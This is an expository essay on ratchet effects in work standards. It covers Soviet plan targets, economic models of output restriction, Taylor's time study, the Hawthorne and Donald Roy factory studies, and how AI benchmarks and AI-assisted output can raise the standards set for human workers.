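# Ratchet effects when AI systems set performance standards for human workers

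## What a ratchet effect is and how machines come to set standards

A ratchet effect arises when high output now raises the standard that a worker must meet later. The name comes from a toothed wheel that turns only one way. A worker who has a fast week gets a brief reward but must keep meeting the higher standard, and so has a reason to produce less. Economists use the term for both the rule that raises the standard and the slowdown that follows. Managers long applied such rules using stopwatches and production plans. Software can now apply them using scanner records, and in some jobs the standard comes from a machine's own performance.

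*Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) describes a firm that fills online orders from a warehouse. Its pickers collect products from storage, scan each one and put it in a delivery container. For some new pickers, the firm tried setting the target for weeks seven to nine halfway between the picker's own speed in weeks four to six and the average speed of experienced workers. If experienced workers average 100 scans an hour and a new picker manages 120, her new target is 110. She must then scan 10 percent more for the same bonus than if she had kept to 100. The firm also paid no bonus below a certain level of output relative to the target, so the minimum she must scan to earn any bonus rises too.

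### The vocabulary

A piece rate is pay per unit produced rather than per hour. The picker's pay combines an hourly wage with a bonus that grows with her scans up to a cap. Her target rate is the speed against which the firm scores those scans, and her quota is the minimum output she needs to keep the bonus. In other workplaces, workers who fall below a quota are disciplined or dismissed. Rate cutting means lowering the pay per unit, or demanding more units for the same money, after an employer sees that workers can produce more.

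Workers can respond by restricting output, which means deliberately producing less than they could, or by gaming the measure, which means raising the number without doing more of what the employer wants. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a company that set its staff a target for the number of queries they sent to AI tools, which some employees reached with repeated or off-task queries. Restriction hides a worker's capacity but leaves the count accurate. Gaming is worse for an employer who plans to base decisions on the count, because it makes the count an unreliable measure of useful work.

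Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time or score work, or to discipline workers. It doesn't require artificial intelligence in the current sense. In the picker's warehouse, the essential equipment was a hand scanner that recorded what everyone was doing minute by minute. The firm turned that record into a target by averaging two numbers.

### A ratchet is more than speed-up

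Employers raise the pace of work for many reasons, and most of them involve no ratchet. When a plant manager speeds up a conveyor belt to fill a large order, the workers may end the day just as tired as the picker, but nothing they did last month caused the change, and working more slowly would not have prevented it. If the same manager speeds up the belt because the crew kept pace so easily yesterday, that is a ratchet. An increase is a ratchet if the standard would be lower today had the workers shown less capacity before.

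The difference matters for remedies. An employer can address a ratchet through commitment, meaning a believable promise not to use the output workers reveal to raise the standard. Such a promise does not help workers whose belt runs faster because orders have increased. They need a limit on the pace.

A standard can be based on workers' measured speed without creating a ratchet. Before the trial with new hires, the firm that Abeler and colleagues studied had set its target rates from the average output of all workers over some earlier months. It then kept the rates fixed and told workers it would give them ample notice of any change. A picker who believed this could work as fast as she liked without worrying that her target would suddenly rise.

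The two halves of the effect, the rising standard and workers holding back output, also need separate evidence, and for a long time researchers had much more of it for the rising standard. Joaquin Poblete writes in a study of target setting that field research has shown convincingly that goals tend to go up with past performance. He found that field evidence of workers holding back was scarce and mostly correlational. A field experiment on tree planters was an exception, and the rest of the causal evidence came from laboratories. Evidence that targets rise does not show that workers slow down in response, since they may not notice the rule, may fear dismissal more than a higher target, or may simply like doing the job well.

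### From Soviet factories to economic theory

The term comes from the study of Soviet industry. In *Factory and manager in the USSR*, Berliner (1957) coined the phrase "ratchet principle" for planners' habit of raising a factory's target after it exceeded its plan. A Soviet-type manager typically received a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it, but superiors used the last result to set the next target. A manager who could produce 110 percent of plan therefore had to weigh this year's extra reward against a harder plan in every later year.

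Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, brought the idea into formal economics. He called the use of current performance in setting future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning" and modelled the manager's choice over many periods, taking the rule for revising targets as given. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought this left out the central difficulty. In practice, planners waited to see what a factory produced and then wrote whatever scheme suited them, rather than binding themselves to a rule. Factory managers knew their capacity better than planners did, but their output revealed it, and they had no assurance about how planners would use that information, so they underproduced. Freixas and colleagues added that the same thing should happen in any long relationship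 in which one side learns about the other's abilities by watching, such as delegation inside a firm or taxation.

The idea extends easily to ordinary employment. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) replaces the planner with a firm that responds to higher output by raising requirements or cutting pay.

Specialists on the Soviet economy disagreed about whether planners ratcheted targets and how managers responded. In 1980, the economist David Granick used statistics to argue that Soviet planners did not ratchet at all. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* disputed this, using East German data in which planners adjusted targets after the event, partly in response to performance, and a rereading of Granick's own Soviet sources. Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, accepted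 that targets followed results but questioned the conventional view that managers would always respond by understating what they could do. Even in the case that gave the effect its name, the evidence that targets followed results is stronger than the evidence that managers understated what they could do.

### Where the standard comes from

Part of the picker's target came from her own past output. This is the ratchet in its purest form, because a worker who holds back gets the whole benefit of doing so. It also occurs outside manual work. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the ratchet effect* describes a hypothetical salesperson with a quarterly goal of $250,000 who sees halfway through the quarter that sales will reach $300,000 or more, expects the boss to raise the next goal, and eases off. The business school IESE points out that employers can easily credit a good result to a better method,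 which lasts, when it came from extra effort, which does not. They then set a target that nobody can keep meeting.

A standard can also come from co-workers. The most famous case, again Soviet, is that of Alexei Stakhanov, a coal hewer who cut 102 tons in a single shift in August 1935, against a norm of seven. According to *The new Stakhanovites* (Machajewski, 2026), a newsletter essay that draws on the historian Lewis Siegelbaum, the official story left out two helpers who propped up the roof behind him while he cut. Hewers normally stopped cutting to do that job themselves. In 1936 the state raised output norms across industry. Most workers were on piece rates, so a higher norm meant less pay for the same shift, and some of them beat up the Stakhanovites whose records had raised their quotas.

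Group incentives help explain that violence. When the target is an average over many people, one person's restraint hardly moves it, and a worker who slows down alone mostly loses money. The group still gains if everyone slows down, so workers must enforce restraint on each other, and a fast colleague becomes a threat. A peer-relative standard, such as discipline for the slowest five percent, has the opposite effect. Somebody is always in the bottom five percent, however fast the group works, so each worker has a reason to work faster than the others, and the standard can rise without a manager raising it.

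The remaining source is a machine's output, where the ratchet effect only partly applies. Tennis officials who work alongside ball-tracking cameras cannot make the cameras less accurate by calling lines badly. The benchmark rises when engineers improve the equipment, and officials who held back would only look worse. For the individual worker, this is closer to speed-up than to a ratchet.

When the benchmark is instead a person using a machine, workers' own output can raise the standard. If employees finish a report in an afternoon with an AI system and their manager sees this, the manager can set a shorter deadline next time, both for them and for colleagues who may not have the same tools or the same kind of report to write. Stakhanov's norm had the same flaw, since it applied to men without helpers. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026)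 covers a poll of 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs, in which 46 percent of those who used AI said their employers expected them to handle more after they started using it. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, paid for the poll. Because the answers are workers' own impressions, they cannot show whether employers were reacting to output they had seen, which would be a ratchet, or whether managers generally believed that AI ought to make people faster.

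### What the machine does

Machines play three roles in setting standards. In the first, a machine measures people's work and computes their target, as the picker's scanner and the firm's software did. The standard still comes from what people have done, but the employer sees more of it. Workers who knew when a man with a stopwatch was coming could slow down for that day. A scanner records every minute, so workers who want to look slow have to work slowly all week and give up the bonus for speed. Continuous measurement also makes targets easier for employers to revise.

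A machine can also pace people. A conveyor belt does this without measuring anybody, since workers must handle each item as it arrives or fall behind. A phone app that hands out one job at a time with a countdown does much the same. Pacing alone is speed-up, and it becomes a ratchet only when a person or program resets the belt's speed or the countdown according to how well people kept up.

Finally, a machine's own performance can be the target, as with the line-calling cameras. The standard then need not draw on anyone's past work. A comparison with the machine that is fair on one measure, such as accuracy on close calls, may still leave out much of the job.

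Real workplaces mix these roles. A delivery app measures riders' performance, uses the results to calculate a time limit, and then uses that limit to pace the next rider. The table classifies each case by its main features.

| Case | Source of the standard | Role of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Piece-rate workshops | Workers' own and co-workers' past output | Little beyond the stopwatch |
| Laboratory tests of output restriction | Participants' earlier output | None essential to the effect |
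| Warehouse trial with individual targets | Half the worker's own speed, half that of experienced co-workers | Measures and computes |
| Amazon's warehouses | Mainly co-workers' output | Measures and computes, with some pacing |
| Food delivery in China | Riders' past delivery times | Measures, computes and paces |
| Robot rival, tennis umpires, radiologists | A machine's output | Serves as the benchmark |
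| Office and software work with generative AI | Output of people using AI, or expectations about it | Serves as the benchmark |
| Company quota on AI queries | A number that management chose and later lowered | Counts use of the machine |

Unlike the other examples, the query quota is not a ratchet, because management lowered it. But the case shows gaming in unusual detail.

### Four questions, and the Soviet answers

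Four questions make such different workplaces comparable: what changes the standard, what the worker stands to lose, how people respond, and how useful the measure is once they have responded. The Soviet factory is a good first case because historians have since been able to check its figures.

Most scholars think a Soviet factory's own results influenced its later plan targets. The manager's bonus and the piece-rate worker's wage were at stake, and after 1936 those who missed the new norms were sometimes accused of sabotage. The textbook response was to hide capacity, but Harrison and Kim (2006), in *Plans, Prices, and Corruption*, also document gaming.

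Planners set most of the important targets in rubles and valued output at fixed "plan prices" so that factories could not meet the targets by charging more. But a new or improved product had no old price, so planners calculated one from the costs that the producer reported. A factory could redesign a machine, overstate its costs, obtain a higher plan price and then shift production toward the new model, which raised output on paper. Some redesigns changed so little that Berliner later wrote of "simulated" innovation. Harrison and Kim argue that tighter plans normally led to more of this cheating, which hid the shortfalls.

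The damage varied with the product. Harrison and Kim compared official Soviet growth rates for 1951 to 1987 with CIA estimates that removed hidden price increases. For fuels, the two rates were nearly the same, at 5.6 and 5.5 percent a year. For machinery, which can always be redesigned, the official rate was 11.2 percent and the CIA's was 5.6. The CIA's method has its critics, and targets of any kind invite some cheating, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the ratchet. But a planner who relied on the official figures would have believed that machinery output was growing twice as fast as it was, and would have based the next target on that belief.

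## The economic model: why fast work today can cost a worker tomorrow

Weitzman reduced the Soviet planners' habit to one line of algebra:

next target = current target + planned growth + λ × (output − current target)

Planned growth is the increase that planners intended anyway. Lambda (λ) is the share of any surplus over the target that they add to the next target. If the target is 100, the factory makes 120 and λ is one half, the next target is 110 before any planned growth. If λ is zero, past output doesn't affect the next target, so there is no ratchet.

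Suppose the manager earns a dollar for each unit above target and makes one extra unit, this year only. He gains a dollar now, but if λ is one half, next year's target is half a unit higher than it would have been, which costs him 50 cents. The year after, the target is a quarter of a unit higher, then an eighth, and over time the losses add up to a dollar. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, those losses are worth 83 cents today, so the extra unit earns him 17 cents. A smaller λ spreads the losses over more years, so he keeps more.

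Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, use a simpler version for salespeople, in which this month's sales affect only next month's goal. A salesperson earns commission on sales above her goal, and each additional sale tires her more than the last. The effort that suits her best is:

effort = commission × (1 − discount factor × ratchet share) − personal cost

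The discount factor is what a dollar next month is worth to her today. The ratchet share is how much next month's goal rises for each extra dollar she sells. The personal cost reflects her taste for leisure or how difficult her customers are. With a commission of 10, a discount factor of 0.9 and a personal cost of 1, she chooses an effort of 9 if the goal never moves. If next month's goal rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar she sells, she chooses 4.5.

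Real salespeople do seem to respond in this direction. Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of the sales units at CCU, Chile's largest drinks producer, set goals as they saw fit. Some raised a salesperson's goal sharply after a good month, while others hardly raised it at all. The company then moved everyone to a public formula. Sales rose most among people whose supervisors had ratcheted goals the most, by about 19 percent for each standard deviation of supervisor ratcheting. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that ending ratcheting altogether would increase sales by 34 to 39 percent. They call this an upper bound because no firm could believably promise never to look at past sales.

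The new formula was itself a ratchet. It set each goal at 25 percent of last month's sales, 15 percent of the month before, 10 percent of the month before that and 50 percent of the same month a year earlier. These weights add up to 100 percent, so within a year every extra peso of sales raised later goals by a peso in total. If pay depended on sales minus goal, as in the model, a patient salesperson would gain almost nothing by selling more. Yet average sales, adjusted for season and location, rose by about a fifth after the change. Perhaps salespeople think mainly about next month's goal, which rises by only a quarter of a peso for each extra peso they sell this month. CCU's actual commission also depended on sales divided by goal, starting at about 75 percent of the goal and stopping at 125 percent, so the simple model fits only roughly.

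Daily sales records from after the change are harder to interpret. Salespeople who had reached 90 percent of their monthly goal sold about 12 percent less per day than when they were below 80 percent, and those past 120 percent sold 27 percent less. They may have slowed down because they feared a higher goal, but customers stocking up early in the month would produce a similar pattern, and the cap on commission could explain part of the drop past 120 percent.

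### When pay depends on output divided by target

Many firms pay on the ratio of output to target, which lets them add up different kinds of work. Picking small items and picking heavy ones produce very different scan counts, but a score of 1.1 means 10 percent above target for both. The warehouse firm that tried out moving targets on new hires used this form. In the model that Abeler and colleagues built for it, with the letters simplified:

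score = e ÷ T

T₂ = s × e₁ + (1 − s) × R

Here e is the worker's output per hour, T is her target rate, and the subscripts mark the first and second periods. R is the site rate, the average speed of experienced workers. The weight s is the share of her next target that comes from her own speed. The firm turns the score into money, subject to its quota and cap.

A worker can manage 120 units an hour and has a target of 100. She can work at full speed in both periods, or keep to 100 in the first and speed up only in the second. If the target is fixed, she scores 1.20 in each period by working at full speed, for a total of 2.40. If she holds back at first, she scores 1.00 and then 1.20, for a total of 2.20. Her extra 20 units an hour in the first period are worth 0.20.

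Now suppose the next target is the average of her own speed and a site rate of 100. If she works at 120 from the start, her next target is 110, and the same speed then scores only 120 ÷ 110, or 1.09, for a total of 2.29. If she holds back at first, the target stays at 100 and her total is 2.20. The extra units now add only 0.09, less than half of what they added before. She will still work fast if that gain is worth the extra effort to her.

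Small changes to the scheme can make working at full speed from the start a mistake. If the new target lasts for two periods instead of one, the worker earns a total of 3.38 at full speed and 3.40 by holding back. A cap on pay can have the same effect. If the firm pays nothing extra for a score above 1.10, she earns 1.10 and then 1.09 at full speed. If she eases off to 110 in the first period, she still earns 1.10, and her next target is only 105, so she can reach the cap again. She then earns 2.20 in total instead of 2.19, and does less work.

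### A target shared by twenty workers

Suppose instead that the next target is the average output of 20 workers. If she works at 120 and the others work at 100, the average is 101. Her second-period score falls only from 1.20 to 1.19, so early speed still earns her 0.19 of the original 0.20. But each of her 19 colleagues now scores 0.99 instead of 1.00. Together they lose 0.19, exactly what she gains, so her bonus comes out of theirs.

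If all 20 work at 120, the next target is 120. Each scores 1.20 and then 1.00, a total of 2.20. They could have had the same total by keeping to 100 in the first period, so they gain nothing from working 20 percent faster in that period. One worker can't prevent this by slowing down alone, because she would lower the target only to 119 and would lose 0.19 from her own total. As long as avoiding the extra effort is worth less to her than that 0.19, she does better by working fast, whatever the others do. Some Soviet workers punished fast colleagues, which makes working fast less attractive.

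### When the target is a machine's speed

Suppose the target is instead 150, the output of a machine, and the bonus starts at 90 percent of target, or 135. The worker who can do 120 earns no bonus however hard she works, so she has no financial reason to do more than she needs to keep her job. She also loses the ratchet motive for hiding her speed, because her output no longer affects the target. A colleague who can reach 140 does earn a bonus, and he can work at full speed without raising his own target. These conclusions follow from the formula, not from observations of people working against machines.

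By the same reasoning, workers again have a motive to hold back if the machine learns from them. Suppose a picking robot copies the routes of the fastest human pickers. A shortcut that a picker finds this month then becomes part of next month's benchmark, so she has a reason to keep it to herself. If the robot learns from thousands of people, each has little influence on the benchmark, just as one worker among many has little influence on a shared target, and holding back works only if most of them do it.

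The motive also returns if the employer scores what a person produces with an AI system. Say an office worker handles 100 cases a week alone and 150 with AI, and her target is 100. Her next target will be half her own output plus half a site rate of 100. If she uses AI openly from the start, her next target is 125 and she scores 1.50 and then 1.20, for a total of 2.70. If she hides it in the first period, she scores 1.00 and then 1.50, for a total of 2.50. Open use adds 0.20 to her total, compared with 0.50 if the target were fixed. Hiding also gives her free time, because she can finish her 100 cases in two-thirds of the week, while the picker must spend the whole shift looking busy at a slower pace.

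Scoring the joint work of a person and an AI creates another problem, even when the target stays fixed. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers people whose pay depends only on the accuracy of work they do with an AI assistant. They can submit the assistant's answer unchanged. Suppose a worker would need $5 to make careful checking worth the effort, and checking guarantees a correct answer. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, checking raises her chance of being paid by 10 percentage points, so the employer must pay $50 per correct answer to make it worthwhile. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, the employer must pay $500, and a worker who never checks collects it almost every time. The paper proves more generally that under such pay, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. An employer who uses these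 results to set the next target learns very little about what the worker contributed.

### Why employers move targets

An employer could avoid the ratchet by freezing every target, but frozen targets go out of date. Managers at the warehouse Abeler and colleagues studied wanted moving targets because new machinery and software changed how fast people could work and the mix of products in each area kept shifting. They also expected to learn more about each worker's ability over time.

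A target that never changes can hurt either the firm or the worker. If new equipment lets everyone handle 120 an hour with the effort that used to produce 100, the firm pays bonuses for no extra effort. If the firm moves heavy goods into a picker's area and her speed drops to 80, she loses her bonus while working as hard as ever. Recent output is the most readily available evidence of either change. But an output of 120 can come from better equipment, an able worker or an exhausting week, and often only the worker knows which.

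### Why able workers imitate less able ones

The worker in these examples knows in advance how her next target will be set. If the employer can instead choose new terms after seeing her output, she must also consider what that output reveals about her ability.

Suppose an hour's work costs an able worker $10 in effort and a less able one $14, and the employer can't tell which is which. To keep both, it must pay $14. The able worker then earns $4 more than the job costs her. Economists call this an information rent because she gets it only while the employer doesn't know her ability. If she reveals it, the next offer will be $10, so she wants at least $4 extra now to do so. But if the employer offers $18 to anyone who claims to be able, a less able worker can claim it too, collect $4 more than the job costs him and quit before the pay drops. In *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), Ekmekci, Maestri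 and Wei call this the "take-the-money-and-run" strategy.

The employer can attach a heavier workload to the $18, so that only an able worker finds it worth taking. This can work when there are only two levels of ability. Freixas and colleagues showed that a planner might initially offer a larger bonus per unit than it would in a single deal, to get productive factories to show what they could do. They also showed that factories resist because a productive factory earns more profit the more strongly the planner believes it is unproductive.

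The employer's position is worse when workers' abilities vary continuously. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator who sees a firm's costs but not how efficient the firm is or how hard its manager tries. Laffont and Tirole proved that no first-period scheme leads every type of firm to reveal how efficient it is.

The argument starts with a firm that has revealed its efficiency exactly. It will make no profit in the second period, because the regulator knows how little it needs. If it instead lets its first-period costs rise slightly, to match those of a firm just a little less efficient, it loses almost nothing now, because a small step away from its best choice under the current scheme barely lowers its profit. In the second period it makes a real profit, because the regulator mistakes it for the less efficient firm. Every firm except the least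 efficient has this incentive, so the regulator can't get them all to reveal their efficiency. When firms are close in efficiency, the regulator does best to accept that more and less efficient firms will perform much the same.

On a shop floor, this could look like a crew in which everyone produces about 100 pieces an hour, and a manager might conclude that 100 is all the job allows. Gibbons (1987), in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes*, examined why attempts to introduce piece rates had failed at the turn of the century and reached a similar result. He found that no pay scheme can stop workers from restricting output if they know something relevant that the firm doesn't, the firm can't observe their effort, and neither side can commit itself for the future.

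### Promises, rival employers and comparisons with peers

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the ratchet disappears if the regulator can bind itself. Its best policy is then to offer the same scheme twice and ignore what it learned the first time. But once a firm has revealed its efficiency, the regulator gains by going back on the deal, and there are many ways to do so. A new administration need not honour its predecessor's promises, and a new manager may not either. Contracts are also costly to write, and nobody can specify fair terms for tasks or technologies that don't exist yet.

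An employer with many workers may still keep its promises out of self-interest. In the model of Ekmekci and colleagues, everyone sees when the employer breaks a promise to one worker, and those who have not yet revealed their ability then never do. This deters the employer as long as it still has enough to learn from the others, so able workers must reveal their ability gradually. Once a worker does so, she gets high pay and heavy work at first. Both then decline until her pay just compensates her for the work, so the promise protects her gains only for a time.

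Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that firms help employees talk to one another, so that news of a broken promise spreads. But the same conversations can also help a group agree to work slowly. If software computes a separate target for each worker, colleagues may not be able to tell whether a higher target breaks a promise or corrects for easier work.

Competition from rival employers can keep a firm from cutting a worker's pay even if the firm has made no promise. If another firm will pay the able worker $14, her present employer can't cut her pay to $10. Ekmekci and colleagues credit this point to the economists Kanemoto and MacLeod, who made it in 1992 about competition for workers who already have a job. Charness and colleagues found that such competition nearly eliminates the ratchet effect in their model and experiment. It can even reverse the worker's motive to hide her ability, since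 a worker whose outside offers depend on her record wants to look as able as possible.

For this to work, the rival must be able to see that record, but a picker's scan history normally stays with the warehouse. The hidden knowledge must also be worth something elsewhere, because a rival will pay for general skill but not for a trick that works on only one machine. Finally, there must be a rival employer, and Bojilov and colleagues point out that CCU dominates its industry in Chile, which may be one reason they found such a large effect there.

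The remaining remedy is to judge each worker by the results of others. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed this for regulated monopolies, which have little reason to cut costs if the regulator then cuts their prices. Under Shleifer's scheme, the price a firm receives depends on the costs of identical firms. A firm that cuts its own costs keeps the savings, so each firm cuts costs as far as is worthwhile for society. Shleifer compared this to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, which at the time paid hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis.

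Yardstick competition leaves each of the 20 workers' own output out of her target. If the fast worker does 120 and the others do 100, her next target stays at 100 and she keeps the full 0.20, so she has no individual reason to hold back. The group still has a reason, because her colleagues' targets rise to just over 101, and if everyone speeds up to 120, everyone's target becomes 120.

Shleifer's scheme also requires fair comparisons. It can allow for differences between firms that the regulator can observe, but a worker with a faulty scanner or an awkward aisle may have trouble proving the disadvantage. A more modest use of peer comparisons is to help employers decide which gains should raise a target. IESE describes a study of 376 branches of a travel retailer, similar in size and selling the same products, in which comparisons between branches helped managers tell temporary gains from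 lasting ones. When every branch in a region improves at once, the cause is more likely to last, and a higher target is easier to justify. If only one branch improves, its staff may have worked unusually hard that year.

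## Piece-rate workshops: rate cutting and output restriction

Around 1900, some engineers in American machine shops thought employers could learn how long a job ought to take by having a trained observer time it, instead of guessing from how much workers chose to produce. The engineers called this time study, and many factories used it to set piece rates. Workers responded by slowing down while they were being timed.

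### Setting a price with a stopwatch

The engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor did more than anyone to promote the method. In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1911) used the example of a labourer digging earth and wheeling it away. The observer listed the steps, such as filling the barrow, wheeling it full and returning with it empty, then timed each one repeatedly and averaged the readings. He also allowed for rest and unavoidable delays, which took about 27 percent of the time in this example.

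Suppose a part takes five minutes to make and a 20 percent allowance adds one more, so that a worker can finish ten an hour. An employer who wants to pay $1 an hour sets the price at 10 cents a part. If the worker takes seven and a half minutes while the observer watches, the allowance brings the time to nine minutes and the price rises to 15 cents. Once the observer has gone, the worker can return to his old speed and earn $1.50 an hour, or earn $1 in 40 minutes and rest for 20.

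Time-study men knew about this trick. Taylor preferred to time the best workers at full speed, and suggested paying them extra for it. His colleague Sanford Thompson designed a notebook with up to three stopwatches hidden in the cover, for timing labourers without their knowledge. Taylor disapproved of spying as a general policy but found the notebook useful where open timing would cause an argument.

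Taylor called deliberate slow work "soldiering". He attributed some of it to laziness, but thought "systematic" soldiering, in which workers hid from their employer how fast a job could be done, was the greater evil. In *Principles of Scientific Management* (Taylor, 1911), he wrote that many men did no more than a third to a half of a proper day's work, and that their workmates would abuse anyone who did his best. He blamed employers for much of this, because most of them had a fixed idea of what each class of worker should earn in a day, and once convinced that a man could do more, they found a way to make him do it for little or no extra pay. A worker who had been through two or three cuts to his piece rate became determined to have no more.

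This is the ratchet effect, though Taylor did not call it that. His remedy was to take control of speed away from the workers by measuring the job accurately and paying 30 to 100 percent above the usual wage for meeting the measured standard. He predicted that workers and employers would come to accept scientifically timed standards as fair.

Taylor's own instructions help explain why workers didn't accept his standards as scientific. His sample instruction card gives 65 minutes as the "proper time" for a job but sets the first bonus at 108 minutes, a figure someone had to choose. Taylor thought the task should lie somewhere between what an average man and a first-class man could do, with the exact point depending on the local labour market. He would set it high in Philadelphia and perhaps lower in a small country town. Timing the work couldn't determine where to set the task, so a worker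 who thought it too harsh had no reason to regard it as science.

The method also didn't stop an employer from timing the job again. Taylor insisted that the higher pay must be permanent, but that was a promise, and measuring the job more accurately didn't make it easier to believe. If anything, the measurement showed the employer how much there was to gain by breaking it.

### Ceilings without unions

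Mathewson's *Restriction of output among unorganized workers* (1931) found that workers held back output even without trade unions, which many employers blamed for slow work. He and his assistants took jobs alongside the people they studied in non-union workplaces. Workers there restricted output for fear of rate cuts and layoffs, sometimes with a foreman's encouragement. The evidence is a collection of separate cases, which shows how varied the practice was but gives no reliable estimate of how much output employers lost.

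A more detailed record comes from Western Electric's Hawthorne works near Chicago. From November 1931 to May 1932, researchers watched 14 men who wired, soldered and inspected banks of terminals for telephone switches. Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson described the results in *Management and the Worker* (1939). The wiremen considered two finished units a proper day's work, or 6,000 to 6,600 connections depending on the type. They called a man who did much more a "rate-buster" and one who did much less a "chiseler". They might "bing" a rate-buster, which meant punching him hard on the upper arm.

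The pay system helps explain why the workers disliked both slow and fast colleagues. The company pooled the department's piecework earnings, so a slow man was paid partly for the others' work. A fast man earned little extra for himself and might cause the standard to be raised for everyone.

The men also adjusted their reports. They left some finished connections unreported on good days and claimed them on bad ones, so their output looked steadier than it was. They overstated the time they lost to stoppages outside their control, which made their hourly output look higher. A manager who used these records to set a standard would have misjudged both how fast the men could work and how much their speed varied.

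Elton Mayo, the Harvard professor most closely associated with the Hawthorne research, thought the men restricted output because they didn't understand management's economic reasoning. In his view, constant technical change frustrated them, and they adopted a social code opposed to it. Western Electric's reputation for never cutting a piece rate seemed to support him. But John Mills, an engineer who had worked for the Bell telephone company, later said that when a job there paid more than the company intended, engineers redesigned the job and the company then set new terms for it. Workers who expected high output to cost them money may therefore have been right.

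### Donald Roy's ten-month diary

Donald Roy, a sociology student at the University of Chicago, took a factory job to pay for his studies. For 11 months in 1944 and 1945 he ran a radial drill, which bores holes in metal parts, in a plant that made engines, jacks and railway equipment. He told neither managers nor workmates about his research, and for ten of those months he kept a diary, written mostly from memory after each shift. His article came out in 1952 and later in French translation as Roy (2000), *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique*.

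The plant guaranteed Roy 85 cents an hour. On piecework, he received either that or the value of his pieces, whichever was greater. His diary covers 1,351 hours of piecework on dozens of different jobs. The value of his hourly output clustered around two figures, although it should have clustered around a single middle figure if the jobs' difficulty had varied smoothly and he had worked equally hard at all of them.

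| Value of pieces turned in per hour | Share of piecework hours |
|---|---|
| Under 35 cents | 7.7% |
| 35 to 54 cents | 21.8% |
| 55 to 84 cents | 13.3% |
| Below 85 cents, exact figure unknown | 7.7% |
| 85 cents to $1.14 | 6.6% |
| $1.15 to $1.24 | 6.1% |
| $1.25 to $1.34 | 36.7% |
| $1.65 to $1.74 | 0.1% |

Learning can't explain the two peaks, because both appear in his first four months and again in his last six. As he gained skill, the share of hours in which he earned more than the guarantee rose from 28 to 66 percent, but the upper peak stayed where it was.

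Other operators had told him to limit his output. Before he started on a machine, an experienced driller whom he calls Jack Starkey told him that $1.25 an hour was the most anyone should turn in. Starkey said that if he himself turned in $1.50 an hour on the pump bodies he was drilling, the company would pay him once, and then the methods department would retime the job and halve the price. He later described two men on different shifts who had competed on the same machine until they reached $1.65 an hour. The company then halved the price, and nobody else wanted the job. Starkey put the highest safe figure at $1.29 an hour.

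On easy jobs, which they called "gravy", the men therefore stopped when they reached the ceiling. Roy would finish his quota, put some extra pieces aside in a "kitty" for another day, and sit around talking. On one June shift he worked productively for three and a half hours out of eight. Ed Sokolsky, a skilled operator on the night shift, told Roy of doing ten hours' work in four on one job.

Roy estimated the lost time in two ways. From March to August, he recorded an average of 1.39 idle hours per eight-hour day on jobs where he kept to the ceiling, and about two hours a day by the end of that period. He also tested how fast he could work on 20 jobs that could pay more than $1.30 an hour. His best speeds on these jobs implied that he was losing 2.9 hours a day and could have produced 57 percent more.

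Roy's first estimate is safer because it counts hours in which he had visibly stopped work. The second assumes that he could have kept up his test speed all day. On one type of bracket he reached $2.55 an hour in a one-hour test but averaged $2.04 over a full shift. He used the higher figure, which gives 57 lost hours on that job, while the lower one gives 43. Roy still thought his estimates were too low, because the best operators were faster than he was and would have taught the others their methods if they had had a reason to.

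### Slow work on hard jobs

The lower peak, by contrast, arose because a man who expected to make less than about $1 an hour on a job usually gave up on it, drew his guaranteed 85 cents and turned in perhaps 50 cents' worth of pieces. Extra pieces earned him nothing while his output was below the guarantee, so he would have had little reason to work harder even if the company had promised never to cut another price.

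Some operators also slowed down to get a price raised. For at least nine months, the men on Starkey's machine fought the methods department over the price for the base of a hinge. The job paid 23 cents a piece and they wanted 38, so they held output to two or three an hour. One evening the operator Al McCann worked steadily but very slowly while the foreman sat behind him for at least an hour. The company eventually raised the price to 28 cents and then to 31. McCann had said that he could make one hinge base every 16 minutes at best. A few weeks later he gave up hope of another rise, sped up his drill, and was soon finishing a day's quota in six hours, or about 11 minutes a piece.

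McCann's estimate of his own capacity was badly wrong, and he may have believed it. An employer who asked him in good faith how fast he could work would still have received a useless answer. Restriction can hide how much output a job allows from workers as well as from management.

Roy noticed the same thing in his own work. On the day the company did a time study of a batch of gear parts, he followed his workmates' advice and made 64. He guessed that 100 was the most he could make. The next day, after the company had set the price, he made 150 in seven and a half hours.

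Roy's evidence comes from one department of one plant during wartime, when workers couldn't easily change jobs and unions had promised not to strike. He ranked himself near the middle of his shift in skill. His diary is strong evidence that the men in that shop held back a lot of output and constantly talked about doing so in terms of rate cuts. He added that such talk doesn't prove what caused the restriction.

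### The same plant thirty years later

In 1974 Michael Burawoy, also a Chicago student, took a job as a machine operator and discovered he was in Roy's old plant, now under new owners. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), he reported that operators still limited their output to a ceiling, now 140 percent of the standard rate, and still kept kitties of finished pieces.

Burawoy asked why the operators worked as hard as they did, whereas Roy had asked why they didn't work harder. He argued that "making out", the operators' phrase for beating the rate, had become an absorbing game. It gave structure to a boring day, and people who cared about winning stopped questioning the game's rules or who profited from it. The operators in Roy's shop had fought with the methods department. Burawoy found less hostility toward management and more friction among workers, since an operator's success depended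 on how quickly others brought him tools and materials. He thought union grievance procedures and chances of promotion within the firm had contributed to this change.

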